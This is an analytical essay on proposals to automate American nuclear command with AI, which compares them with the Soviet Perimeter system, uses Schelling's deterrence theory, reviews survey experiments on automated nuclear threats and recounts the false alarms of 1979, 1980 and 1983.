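The objection about deaths is weaker than it seems, because a retaliatory missile does not stop warheads already on their way. An early launch could save American missiles from destruction in their silos, but not American cities. It could therefore save lives only by deterring an attack, and a later but dependable retaliation also deters. Lowther and McGiffin also discussed later retaliation without mentioning the missile submarines that the United States already keeps at sea, which their critics soon brought up.

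Under preemption, the United States would avoid the time problem by striking first. It would invest in intelligence about enemy preparations and adopt a policy of attacking once it judged an enemy attack imminent. Lowther and McGiffin called this "antithetical to American values", though they thought it might be more acceptable than the destruction of American society. Signs that an enemy is preparing to attack are weaker evidence than missiles in the air, so a president who followed this policy would gain time but run a greater risk of starting a war by misreading the evidence.

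The remaining option was to put the adversary in equal danger. If the United States stationed missiles near Russian or Chinese borders and put nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines, its rivals would have as little time to respond to an attack as it had, and might agree to arms control. Lowther and McGiffin thought the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles came about this way. They recognized that the plan would fail if a single power, such as China, refused to take part, because a race for first-strike advantage would follow. The Soviet reaction to the Pershing II missiles suggests another drawback, since leaders who believe they are the target have the most reason to want a dead hand.

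The fourth option was an AI command system. The advocates pointed to a model for it at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which had a project on software that reasons about how events unfold. Such a system would combine information about the context and timing of an attack, quickly work out what was happening and produce a matching response. The president would decide in advance what response should follow a given action, and the AI would detect the action, pick the appropriate response from the approved options and direct it.

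They hedged this proposal heavily. They wrote that the United States "may need" such a system and that every option carried significant risk. A general AI that learns might be much harder to build than a narrow one, because nobody can practise nuclear war repeatedly, as the program AlphaGo Zero practised the board game Go. They thought AI was perhaps best suited to helping humans by detecting an attack and finding the planned option that best met criteria its programmers had set. Even in that role, they expected it to relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree". They acknowledged that AI had failed many times, and they ended by writing that the choice among the options was not their primary concern.

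Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, a report for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought they clearly favoured the AI option despite their hedges. The article's title supports his reading, but the hedges leave the article with two different proposals. One is software that helps humans detect an attack and compare options, which belongs with other decision support on the second rung of the ladder of automation. The other is a system that "detects, decides, and directs" by itself, which belongs on the fourth rung, above Perimeter. Most of the criticism was aimed at the second proposal, the one that could have justified the title.

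### How the design differs from Perimeter

Lowther and McGiffin insisted that their system would be "far more than an automated 'dead man' switch". They were right, but most of the differences make their design riskier than such a switch.

| | Perimeter, as the Soviet Union ran it | The fully automated version of the 2019 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Signs of nuclear explosions, together with dead links to the high command | The machine's own assessment of an incoming attack |
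| When it is on | Only in a crisis, after leaders activate it | No stated rule, but an answer to surprise attack would have to run all the time |
| Response | Launch of the missiles that have survived | One of several options the president has approved |
| Last human act | A crew in a bunker sends the order | The president approves the options, possibly long before the attack |

The most important difference between the American proposal and Perimeter is the trigger. Perimeter waits for explosions, which a faulty satellite cannot produce, but the American system would not necessarily wait for a detonation, as Field noted. The Soviet system was meant to relieve leaders of the pressure to "use or lose" their weapons, as *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) puts it. The American design would have acted on the warning itself. This makes it a form of launch on warning, except that the president decides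 before the alarm instead of after it. Lowther later called this sequence "decide-detect-direct" in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019).

A decision made in advance is still a human decision, and American presidents have made such decisions before. A system that could choose among responses might avoid the indiscriminate attack on China that the Furtherance orders required. But to choose well, it would have to identify the attacker, and the weapons that Lowther and McGiffin feared make this harder. If a cruise missile were launched from a shipping container on a cargo ship, its flight path would lead back to a point in the ocean, but not necessarily to the country responsible. A president could wait for intelligence, telephone other leaders or hold back. An automated system could do such things only if someone had included waiting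 among its approved responses.

The choice of technology adds to the difficulty. Perimeter follows fixed rules, so its designers could list the conditions under which it would pass on launch authority. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn that a launch system built on complex machine learning would be more opaque than a rule-based one, and that people might not understand how it reached its decisions. A president who approved a list of responses might therefore also be approving a method of choosing among them that nobody could fully explain.

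American military doctrine assigns five essential functions to nuclear command and control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. The 2019 proposal would have automated roughly the last three, detecting, deciding and directing, which are the functions that matter once an attack has begun. Humans would have kept force management and planning, which they carry out in peacetime.

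### Do the new weapons shorten the warning?

Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, went through the list of threats in a reply published the following month, *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019). He pointed out that on a long flight a glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, and so gives leaders more time. The physics supports him. Lowther and McGiffin quoted a speed of Mach 20 to show the danger, but at the height where gliders fly that is roughly 6 kilometres a second, which is slower than the weapons that the American warning system was built to detect.

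O'Brien went a little too far when he concluded that gliders reduce the pressure on a president, because they give the president more time in total but less time with good information. He conceded that their targets are harder to predict, but thought the president would still know how many were coming and could use that to judge the scale of the attack. That number is useful, but the president cannot tell from it whether the capital is a target, and the radar warning still comes late.

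The six-minute figure for hypersonic cruise missiles is more serious, but it depends on where the missile is launched. Lowther and McGiffin gave the speed of such missiles as Mach 5, which would take them a little over 500 kilometres in six minutes. A ship, submarine or aircraft would therefore have to come fairly close to the American coast to threaten Washington in that time. Six minutes would still be considerably less than the 15 minutes or so that a ballistic missile from a nearby submarine allows. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that Russia and China were still developing these missiles in 2019.

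O'Brien accepted that submarines could fire ordinary cruise missiles at the capital and that radar has trouble detecting them, but he replied that this has been true for decades. During the Cold War, dozens of Soviet attack submarines could have launched such a strike, and the United States responded by dispersing its leaders among fixed and mobile sites. It later placed interceptors around Washington and tried, without success, to watch for low-flying missiles with radars on tethered balloons. The problem is therefore old, which is a good reply to the claim that an era has ended, but the failure of the balloon project suggests that nobody has solved it.

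O'Brien gave less weight to Russia's two strangest weapons. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered intercontinental torpedo, could destroy a port, but it could not reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska and would have trouble getting close enough to Washington to threaten the leadership. Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, would be hard to detect, but no harder than other cruise missiles. He added that President Putin had openly described the new weapons as a way past American missile defences. That is probably their main purpose. But a missile that can get past defences can also hit a command post, so the argument based on Russia's intentions is weaker than those based on the weapons' speed and range.

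Even where warning time does shrink, a faster decision-maker may not be the solution. AI could shorten the time that people spend assessing data, conferring and choosing, but it could not extend a radar's range beyond the horizon. The stealthy cruise missile is the best evidence for the time-compression argument, yet a system that responds to incoming attacks would be least useful against it, because such a system cannot respond to a missile that its sensors have missed. Perimeter would do better in that case, since it waits for the explosion. Lowther and McGiffin partly addressed this problem by quoting the researcher Vincent Boulanin, who wrote that machine learning could improve detection by early-warning systems. That is a good argument for using AI at the lowest levels of automation, where it would not need the ability to launch weapons.

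### Submarines and the order they need

Critics also questioned whether the United States has to retaliate within minutes. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military innovation, told Field that a country with a secure second strike can tolerate some variation in the speed of an attack because it can always retaliate later. He expected the American government's confidence in its second strike to keep it from building an AI command system. O'Brien similarly argued that even if a weapon destroyed the submarine bases, other missile submarines would be at sea.

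Lowther replied in October 2019 that he and McGiffin disagreed with people who saw no substantial threat to the nuclear forces or to the systems that make a second strike possible. He listed glide vehicles, cyber operations, electromagnetic pulse and stealthy cruise missiles as continuing dangers to the command system. None of these is a way of finding a submerged submarine, and he did not suggest one. Neither man based his argument in 2019 on the possibility that better sensors might some day make submarines easier to track and so weaken the case for relying on them.

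Lowther's argument about communications was stronger. The American command system has a "thick line", the full peacetime network, and a "thin line", a smaller set of links that should survive a nuclear attack. He feared that both might fail before the president had assessed the attack, gone through the options and given an order. A surviving submarine is no use as a deterrent if no order can reach it. People who would reject his remedy share much of this premise. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* calls modernisation of the system "long-overdue" and notes that it has received less attention than the missiles and bombers. The Arms Control Association's *'Skynet' Revisited*, which is critical of automation, accepts that the system's operational problems have grown more severe, partly because conventional weapons have become more destructive.

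But an AI would need those links as much as a president does. If an attack has cut the lines to the forces, a machine at headquarters cannot get an order through either. It could avoid the problem only by ordering the launch before the lines failed, which would mean acting on warning. The Soviet command rockets dealt with the broken link directly. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal was mainly about speeding up the decision to launch, but the weakness that best supported their case was in transmitting the order.

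O'Brien recommended more conventional measures: mobile command posts, redundant infrastructure and in-flight refuelling for the next presidential aircraft, so that a president could stay in the air longer while deciding what to do. He also suggested that submarines could carry a letter of last resort, as British ones do. The letter would be a bigger change than he implied, because it would bring back pre-delegation and would be useless unless the crew could also unlock the weapons. The other measures do not have these drawbacks, and they keep a person alive and in contact with the forces, as the submarine argument requires.

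Seven years later, Horowitz and Joshua Schwartz recommended that nuclear-armed states strengthen their second-strike forces, partly because a state that feels safe from decapitation has less reason to automate. This is close to the first option Lowther and McGiffin considered, which they found too costly. Because submarines are already at sea, much of that cost, such as the expense of putting land-based missiles on roads and railways, may be avoidable.

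### Could a machine judge the attack?

Even if a president no longer had enough time to decide, the system would still have to recognise an attack correctly, and Horowitz doubted that anyone could train it to. Machine learning needs many examples, and no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so an early-warning algorithm would have to learn entirely from simulated attacks. He also worried about automation bias, since an officer who trusts the machine may not question it when it is wrong.

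O'Brien criticized the comparison with Go because a Go program can always see the whole board. In a crisis, an adversary has good reason to feed false data to the other side's sensors, and a conventional war may damage the satellites and networks on which nuclear warning depends. A system that treats each lost data feed as a sign of attack is dangerous. If its designers make it tolerate such losses, O'Brien asked, how would it solve the time problem any better than the humans it replaces? Lowther and McGiffin did not answer this in their original article, beyond admitting that AI would have difficulty learning.

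Lowther answered in general terms that critics expected perfection from AI but not from people, who make mistakes under stress and in groups. He argued that the world had avoided nuclear disaster through layers of checks, and that an AI system would need them too. His point about humans is fair, but human checks take up the time he believed was running out. Software checks would be faster, but they may all be wrong at once if they rely on the same sensors.

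He also predicted that the limitations of AI in 2019 might not last for one, five or ten years, and on this point he did better than his critics. O'Brien had written that there was no guarantee AI would ever manage the level of control required. By August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz thought recent advances made it easy to believe, on technical grounds, that a state could automate nuclear launch. But there is still no data from real nuclear attacks to train such a system on. Human officers have never seen a real nuclear attack either, and they also train on exercises, so the lack of data does not by itself prove that a person would judge better. It does mean that nobody can measure how often a launch system would be wrong in the one situation it exists for, and if launch were automated, no one could overrule it.

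None of the critics wanted to keep AI out of nuclear matters altogether. O'Brien argued that it might have helped in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base known for storing nuclear warheads, and later photographs of it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the two until January 1963, months after American commanders had been planning to bomb and invade the island. Software that connected such reports in time could have warned Kennedy that an invasion force might face nuclear weapons. O'Brien concluded that AI should aid decisions but never make them, a position close to the more cautious of the two proposals in the article he was attacking.

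### The sequel and the official response

In his October reply, Lowther complained that critics had attacked a straw-man version of the article. He said that he and McGiffin had chosen a provocative title to draw readers to a neglected subject, and that AI was only one of four possible solutions. He wrote that the design of the future system would be decided over the coming decade.

On 28 March 2024 Lowther and McGiffin published a sequel, "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever", in War on the Rocks, the online magazine that had run the original article. In 2019 Lowther had distanced himself from the phrase "Dead Hand", defending the title as a way to get attention. The new title repeated the phrase without quotation marks and made a stronger claim.

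The notes to *Enhancing Decision-Making*, a NucleCast podcast episode on which they appeared together, also describe them as arguing for "an AI-enabled NC3 system with a dead hand", and as discussing its strengths and weaknesses. This is a firmer commitment than anything in the body of their 2019 article, which presented AI as one option among four and carefully distinguished their system from a dead man's switch. The system discussed on the podcast would also use AI tools to improve the speed and quality of decisions, which is ordinary decision support that many people who oppose automated launch would accept.

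The proposal has won no visible official support. Air University, the Air Force's centre for professional education, carried the 2019 article on its website, which brought the idea to a military audience but was not an endorsement. Lowther's October reply included the usual notice that his views were not the government's. Air Force and Space Force officers who discussed AI in nuclear command on a panel wanted it to speed up decisions and to carry orders quickly and securely. TWZ's *This is how the military wants AI to help control America's nuclear arsenal* reported that officials also stressed that a machine alone would never be in a position to decide on nuclear use.

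The Pentagon has not hurried to adopt the milder forms either. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" to the Pentagon's other uses of AI, such as intelligence analysis and planning, although work continues on protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack. Even the conservative Heritage Foundation proposes much less than Lowther and McGiffin did. Its *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* recommends that the military use AI, including large language models, to understand how a conflict might escalate.

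## Does automation make a nuclear threat more believable?

Automation can make a nuclear threat more believable because it prevents leaders from losing their nerve and deciding not to retaliate. But an opponent who faces catastrophe should usually back down at even a small chance of it, so the extra certainty adds less than it seems to. It also means that an accident or a misjudgement would do much more harm. When researchers presented members of the British public and Parliament with scenarios involving automated threats, the effects were modest and not entirely consistent.

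Lowther and McGiffin wanted a machine mainly for its speed, whereas the attraction of Kahn's hypothetical doomsday machine was that nobody could call it off. To see why this might matter, suppose an attack has destroyed a country's cities despite its leaders' threat to retaliate. Retaliation would now kill millions of people, save none of the country's own, and perhaps bring a further attack on whatever is left. An enemy who foresees this may conclude that the leaders would not retaliate.

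The problem is worse when less than national survival is at stake. If a government threatens a nuclear strike to keep others out of a war it has started, carrying out the threat would expose it to nuclear retaliation it could have avoided by doing nothing. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, models such threats as a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept the result or punish the victim. Punishing the victim also hurts the threatener, so most threats are somewhat implausible from the start, and the threatener has to make them plausible enough to work.

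### Commitment and chance

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), described one way to make a threat believable, which is to give up in advance the choice of whether to carry it out. He called American troops in Europe a "trip wire" because a Soviet attack would draw the United States into the war whether or not it then wanted to be involved. Someone who says only that he may act admits that he can still decide, and his opponent can guess that he will decide against hurting himself. Schelling thought that a threatener, as a rule, has to say that he will act and arrange matters so that he would have to.

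The other way needs no firm commitment, as long as the threatener does not fully control what happens. Schelling's example is an unintended war. In a crisis both sides put their forces on alert, and the chance rises that a false alarm, a panic or a misreading of the other side's plans will start a war. A government considering aggression has to allow for that chance even if it is sure that its opponent would never choose all-out war. The threat also remains believable after a government defies it and no war follows, because the next crisis is no safer, just as surviving a round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is harmless.

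An automated launch system would commit its owner to launching if the system's conditions were met, and it would also increase the chance of a war that nobody had ordered.

Schelling also explained why someone making a threat might prefer a risk of disaster to a certainty of it. In his example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who floors the accelerator and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker would not believe words alone, so the driver has to run some risk of a crash. This works only because speeding carries a moderate risk. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to leave the road at sixty, the driver could not use its speed as a threat. A fully automatic launch system resembles that second car, because crossing its trigger line brings on a launch rather than a moderate risk of one.

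### How much certainty does a threat need?

A small model shows what certainty is worth. Suppose that a challenger gains G if it defies a threat and nothing happens, and loses L if its defiance leads to war. If it holds back, it gains and loses nothing. When the chance of war is p, defiance is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, so the challenger does better to hold back once

p > G / (G + L).

With G = 1 and L = 99, the threshold is 1 per cent. Schelling derived the same condition using a gain of 1 and a loss of X, which gives a threshold of 1/(1 + X).

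A nuclear threat can therefore work even if it would probably not be carried out. If an attacker sees a 5 per cent chance that some surviving commander will retaliate, it already faces five times the risk needed to deter it, and a machine that raised the chance to 100 per cent would add nothing. Automation can add more when the attacker has a lot to gain. A government that expects to be attacked anyway may see a large advantage in striking first. If G were 33 instead of 1, the threshold would be 25 per cent.

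The threatener also has to weigh the risk that automation will start a war by mistake. With the same stakes, it gains 1 if the challenger complies and loses 99 in a war. In the best case for automation, a human threat would certainly fail and an automated one would certainly succeed, unless the machine started a war by mistake, which has probability a. Switching the system on is then worth (1 − a) − 99a, or 1 − 100a, which is positive only if a is below 1 per cent. If the human threat would have worked half the time, the limit falls to 0.5 per cent, and if it would have worked nine times out of ten, to 0.1 per cent. These limits cover the whole time the system is on, and an accident risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to about 1 per cent over a decade.

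Apart from the risk of accidents, an opponent may defy a threat that ought to have worked. Schelling notes that this could happen because the threatener misjudged what the opponent wants, the message did not get through, or the opponent had already committed itself. With the stakes above, a threat of certain launch is worth making only if the chance of such defiance is below 1 per cent. A threat with a 2 per cent chance of launch would still deter, and it would be worth making even if the chance of defiance were one in three, because defiance would usually not lead to war.

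Schelling applied similar reasoning to accidents. In his example, the more readily a watchdog bites trespassers, the more readily it also bites innocent passers-by. If the risk of accidental launch grows in the same way, a threat fifty times stronger brings fifty times the risk. He concluded that the best threat is barely strong enough to work. If a human has to carry out the last step, retaliation stays uncertain without any special design, because nobody can be sure what that officer will do.

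The 1 per cent limit depends on the stakes, and a desperate leader may accept a much higher one. If defeat would end his regime and a successful threat were worth 50 to him instead of 1, he could accept an accident risk of about a third. The value of automation also depends on why the enemy doubts retaliation. If the enemy expects the leaders to lose their nerve, a machine that takes the choice away from them deals with that doubt directly. If it expects them to be dead, a system that passes authority to a living crew, like the one the Soviet Union built, solves most of the problem.

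### Testing automated threats

No state is known to have openly threatened to let a machine launch a nuclear strike, so *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) uses survey experiments instead of historical cases. It focuses more on aggression than on retaliation. Sceptics of nuclear blackmail, such as the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, hold that nuclear weapons are of little use except for self-defence, because nobody believes a threat to use them for conquest. Schwartz and Horowitz suspected that an aggressor could make such a threat believable by handing the decision to a computer, which takes the consequences of a nuclear war into account only if it is programmed to.

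Their scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the other, Russia's AI systems would make that decision, launching automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the automated version, the system is on.

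Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and the chance that Russia would use one by mistake even if NATO held back. They also said whether they would support Britain joining other NATO forces in crossing the line.

Study 1, in September 2023, had 800 British respondents, chosen to match the census on age, sex and ethnicity. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about the human one. Of the automated-threat group, 20 per cent "strongly opposed" crossing the line, against 10.9 per cent of the human-threat group. Still, between 42 and 47 per cent of respondents supported crossing it.

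The next two studies were harder tests. In Study 2, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, since a real system might include a human override. In Study 3, they gave this wording to 117 Members of Parliament. Because the sample was small, each MP read both versions, in random order.

| Effect of automation | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
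|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
| Expected nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference; about 39% in both versions |
| Willingness to back down | Higher | No significant difference | Higher; support for crossing the line about 9 points lower |
| Expected accidental use | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

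Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to make a threat more believable, and therefore to make people more likely to back down. Only Study 1 found both effects. In Study 2, people found the automated threat more believable but were not significantly more willing to give in to it. The MPs were more willing to give in but did not find the threat more believable.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and may have backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters if they could point to something as unprecedented as an automated launch system. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them. The difference of nine percentage points in a group of 117 amounts to about ten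 people. The result was significant at roughly the 2 per cent level, but the MPs were asked about three outcomes, and correcting for multiple comparisons would leave it close to the threshold for significance. The study should be repeated with more politicians before anyone bases policy on it.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), the earlier version of the study, also reports responses to a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. In Study 1, 35 per cent of respondents given this warning thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat of either type. Among the MPs, the average estimate was 34.3 per cent after the vague warning, 38.5 per cent after the explicit threat under human control, and 39.1 per cent after the automated one. For the MPs at least, the threat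 was more believable mostly because Putin had stated it openly. Automation had more effect on their willingness to back down. Their support for crossing the line was 13.3 points lower after the automated threat than after the vague warning, and most of that drop came from automation.

Schwartz and Horowitz also expected automated threats to backfire by making Russia look more menacing and raising support for military spending and for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons. In Study 1, automation had no significant effect on any of these. Respondents already saw Russia as very threatening after the human-controlled threat, which left little room for change. An aggressor already making explicit nuclear threats might therefore provoke little extra hostility by automating them. Explicit threats of both types did, however, harden British attitudes compared with the vague warning.

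### From a survey to a crisis

Survey respondents do not have to live with the consequences of their answers, and there is also reason to be cautious about their percentages. In the model above, an MP who saw a 39 per cent chance of nuclear use would support crossing the line only if the gain from defending Estonia was worth at least 64 per cent of the loss from the nuclear strike. An MP could plausibly hold that view, since Putin threatened only "at least one" weapon and abandoning an ally could destroy NATO. But people asked how likely an unprecedented event is may also pick a number in the middle of the scale without much thought. The difference between two groups who read different scenarios is more trustworthy than either group's absolute estimate.

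The results also suggest that the threat would be a very bad bet for Russia. If Russia's stakes were those in the model, switching on a machine certain to launch would be worthwhile only if NATO was more than 99 per cent likely to comply. Between 42 and 47 per cent of citizens wanted to defy the threat. That share is not the probability that their government would defy it, but it suggests that compliance would be far from certain. Putin could reduce the danger by bluffing, or by switching the system off at the last moment, but if NATO expected him to do either, the machine would no longer commit him to launching.

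The scenario removed that doubt by having intelligence agencies confirm that the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz did this to compare two threats in strong form, and they leave the effect of uncertainty to future research. In a later article, they explain why a real opponent might be hard to convince. Political leaders dislike giving up control of important decisions. No government would hand over the source code of its launch system, since the enemy might find a weakness in it. And if claims of automation bring an advantage, a state has a reason to make them without building anything.

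They also list things that might make such a claim more believable: a public statement that puts the leader's reputation at stake, a history of truthful claims, an autocrat known to distrust his officers, or a war the state is losing. The last may be the most dangerous. A leader who faces defeat has the most to gain from a successful threat, so he has more reason to take the risk, and opponents have more reason to believe he has taken it.

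Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an opponent need not be fully convinced that the machine is on, because a reasonable chance may be enough. The model supports this argument. If NATO thought there was one chance in five that an automatic system was running, and no chance that Putin himself would launch, it would still face a 20 per cent risk of nuclear attack. But this weakens the case for building the machine, since a human threat that NATO considered 20 per cent likely to be carried out would work just as well. Human threats can be at least that believable. According to reporting that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 per cent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed.

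An override would let an officer stop a mistaken launch, but it would also restore the human choice that automation was supposed to remove, and an opponent who knew about it could hope that somebody would use it. Without an override, the commitment is stronger but an accident is harder to stop. This choice would be especially difficult in the Estonia scenario, because the fictional system has to recognise missiles and strike aircraft, and a war in the Baltic would involve many of both. Perimeter looks instead for nuclear explosions, which are unmistakable and have never happened in an attack on Russia.

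### What could a secret system deter?

A commitment can influence an opponent only if the opponent knows about it. In *Dr. Strangelove* the Soviet doomsday machine fails to prevent a war because Moscow has not yet announced it. The real Soviet leadership didn't announce Perimeter either. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reports that American intelligence tracked the 1984 test of the system without recognising its purpose. That purpose emerged later, from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system and with American officials who confirmed key details.

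Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could support a claim that its system is automated by demonstrating it. The 1984 test shows that a demonstration achieves little without an explanation. It also suggests that the assumption in the Estonia scenario is too optimistic, since intelligence agencies would have to find out both that an automatic system existed and that somebody had turned it on.

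As long as the United States did not know about Perimeter, the system could have made retaliation more likely after an American attack, but it could not have made attacking look riskier to American planners. They had other reasons to fear retaliation, including Soviet submarines and the fact that they could not be sure of killing everyone with authority to launch. By the arithmetic above, those fears may have been enough to deter an attack.

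The journalist Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed Yarynich, gave three reasons why the Soviet authorities kept Perimeter secret, in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). They were habitually secretive, they worried that the United States would find a way to disable the system, and, most interestingly to Thompson, they had built it partly to deter themselves. Thompson (2009) writes that after the Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany, Soviet planners assumed they would have only 10 to 15 minutes between radar detection and impact. Perimeter was supposed to let leaders wait out a doubtful alarm. Another of Thompson's sources, Zheleznyakov, said the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads", according to an extract in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*.

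Perimeter could have helped Soviet leaders restrain themselves even if only they knew about it, but that does not explain why they kept it secret. Telling the Americans would not have made Soviet leaders less willing to wait before retaliating, and it might have deterred an attack. The self-restraint explanation also comes from men with an interest in presenting the system as a safety device, and it is doubtful how much Perimeter changed Soviet behaviour. The other two reasons explain the secrecy more convincingly, although neither is as well documented as the system's design.

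The fear of sabotage is an example of a dilemma that Schelling described in a footnote. Evidence that proves a threat is real may also help the opponent defeat it. A government may have to reveal how a weapon works to prove it can overcome the enemy's defences, and if it stations troops in a disputed area to prove it will fight, the enemy learns where they are. Convincing evidence of Perimeter might have included the radio bunkers and buried antennas it depended on. Announcing the system without such evidence would have been safer, but the Americans could have dismissed the announcement as a bluff.

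The United States faced less of a dilemma with some of its own measures. In a 2009 KPBS interview, Thompson compared Perimeter with the aircraft that the United States once kept in the air around the clock. He thought the two had similar effects, but Washington told Moscow about the flights because it wanted to deter an attack. Aircraft are easy to advertise because an enemy who knows about them still has to find and destroy them. A launch system that depends on a few bunkers, or on software, is much harder to prove without exposing it.

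Some Soviet officials did see the value of publicity. The 1980s document that proposed an automatic mode also proposed telling the adversary about it, which would have made Perimeter a commitment of the kind Schelling described. Russia has had some of that benefit without such an announcement since Blair made the system public in 1993, and especially since Karakayev confirmed in 2011 that it was on duty. Medvedev could invoke the Dead Hand in 2025 because Americans already knew the name. Khalin's claim that Perimeter can now work automatically adds to the uncertainty and requires almost nothing of Russia, since an outsider cannot tell which mode is in use.

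## How likely is an automated system to launch by mistake?

A machine that launched on warning data alone would probably do so by mistake within a few years, because the American and Soviet warning systems have both given false alarms of attack. A machine that launched only after detecting nuclear explosions and the loss of communication links, as Perimeter does, would launch by mistake much less often. Given the stakes used in the previous section, automating a threat with either machine is worthwhile only if the chance of an accidental war stays below about 1 per cent for the whole time the machine is on.

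### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which runs the warning centre in Colorado, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way, according to the National Security Archive. A simulated attack meant for a test had got into the live system. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the episode to President Carter in a memo forwarded to the White House in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed inconsistencies. They received some data directly from the satellites and radars, which were working normally and detecting nothing. Officials judged the alarm false in less than six minutes, by Brown's count. Ten fighters took off anyway, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war,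 though Carter was not on board.

Journalists reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive, in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), calls this a distortion, because the test software moved into the live display for reasons NORAD could not explain or reproduce. Popular accounts also exaggerate the response. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says bomber crews went to their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. He had some reason to play the incident down, since Carter wrote on the memo that he should have heard about it immediately (Office of the Historian, *National Security Policy*). But the story about the crews may come from the following June, when they did go to their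 aircraft.

That alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Podvig used declassified documents to reconstruct what happened next. Within two minutes a duty officer had ordered bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD replied that no sensor had detected anything, and the display cleared, but at 2:31 it showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display then showed 200 submarine missiles, followed by 220 land-based ones that "had already impacted". The last alert ended at 2:58.

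The cause of the false alert was apparently a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a dummy attack message with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's staff could not see what their computers were sending. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), officers recognised the error within minutes because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were receiving different numbers.

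A well-known story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, probably comes from that night too. His aide William Odom woke him to report some 250 missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call told him it was a false alarm. Kimball dates this to June 1980, though the National Security Archive's account placed it in November 1979. The displays on the June night showed 200 and then 2,020 missiles, a total of 2,220, which is close to Odom's second figure. If the story does come from that night, NORAD had already told Strategic Air Command that its sensors were clear before the larger number appeared.

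The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came from the sensors themselves. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded a bunker that checked warnings from a new satellite system, which reported one American missile launch and then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The system's designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep out natural background light, but near the equinox the sun, the base and the satellite lined up in a way that allowed this reflection. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five missiles and reported a false alarm. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual.

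Several higher command centres still had to assess the 1983 satellite alarm that Petrov doubted, and by either Podvig's or Korobushin's account of Soviet plans, the leaders would have wanted more than a satellite warning before launching. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) therefore overstates Petrov's power over events when it repeats the usual version, in which only his doubts stopped the Soviet Union from launching its missiles. His decision was brave and useful, but nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the attack.

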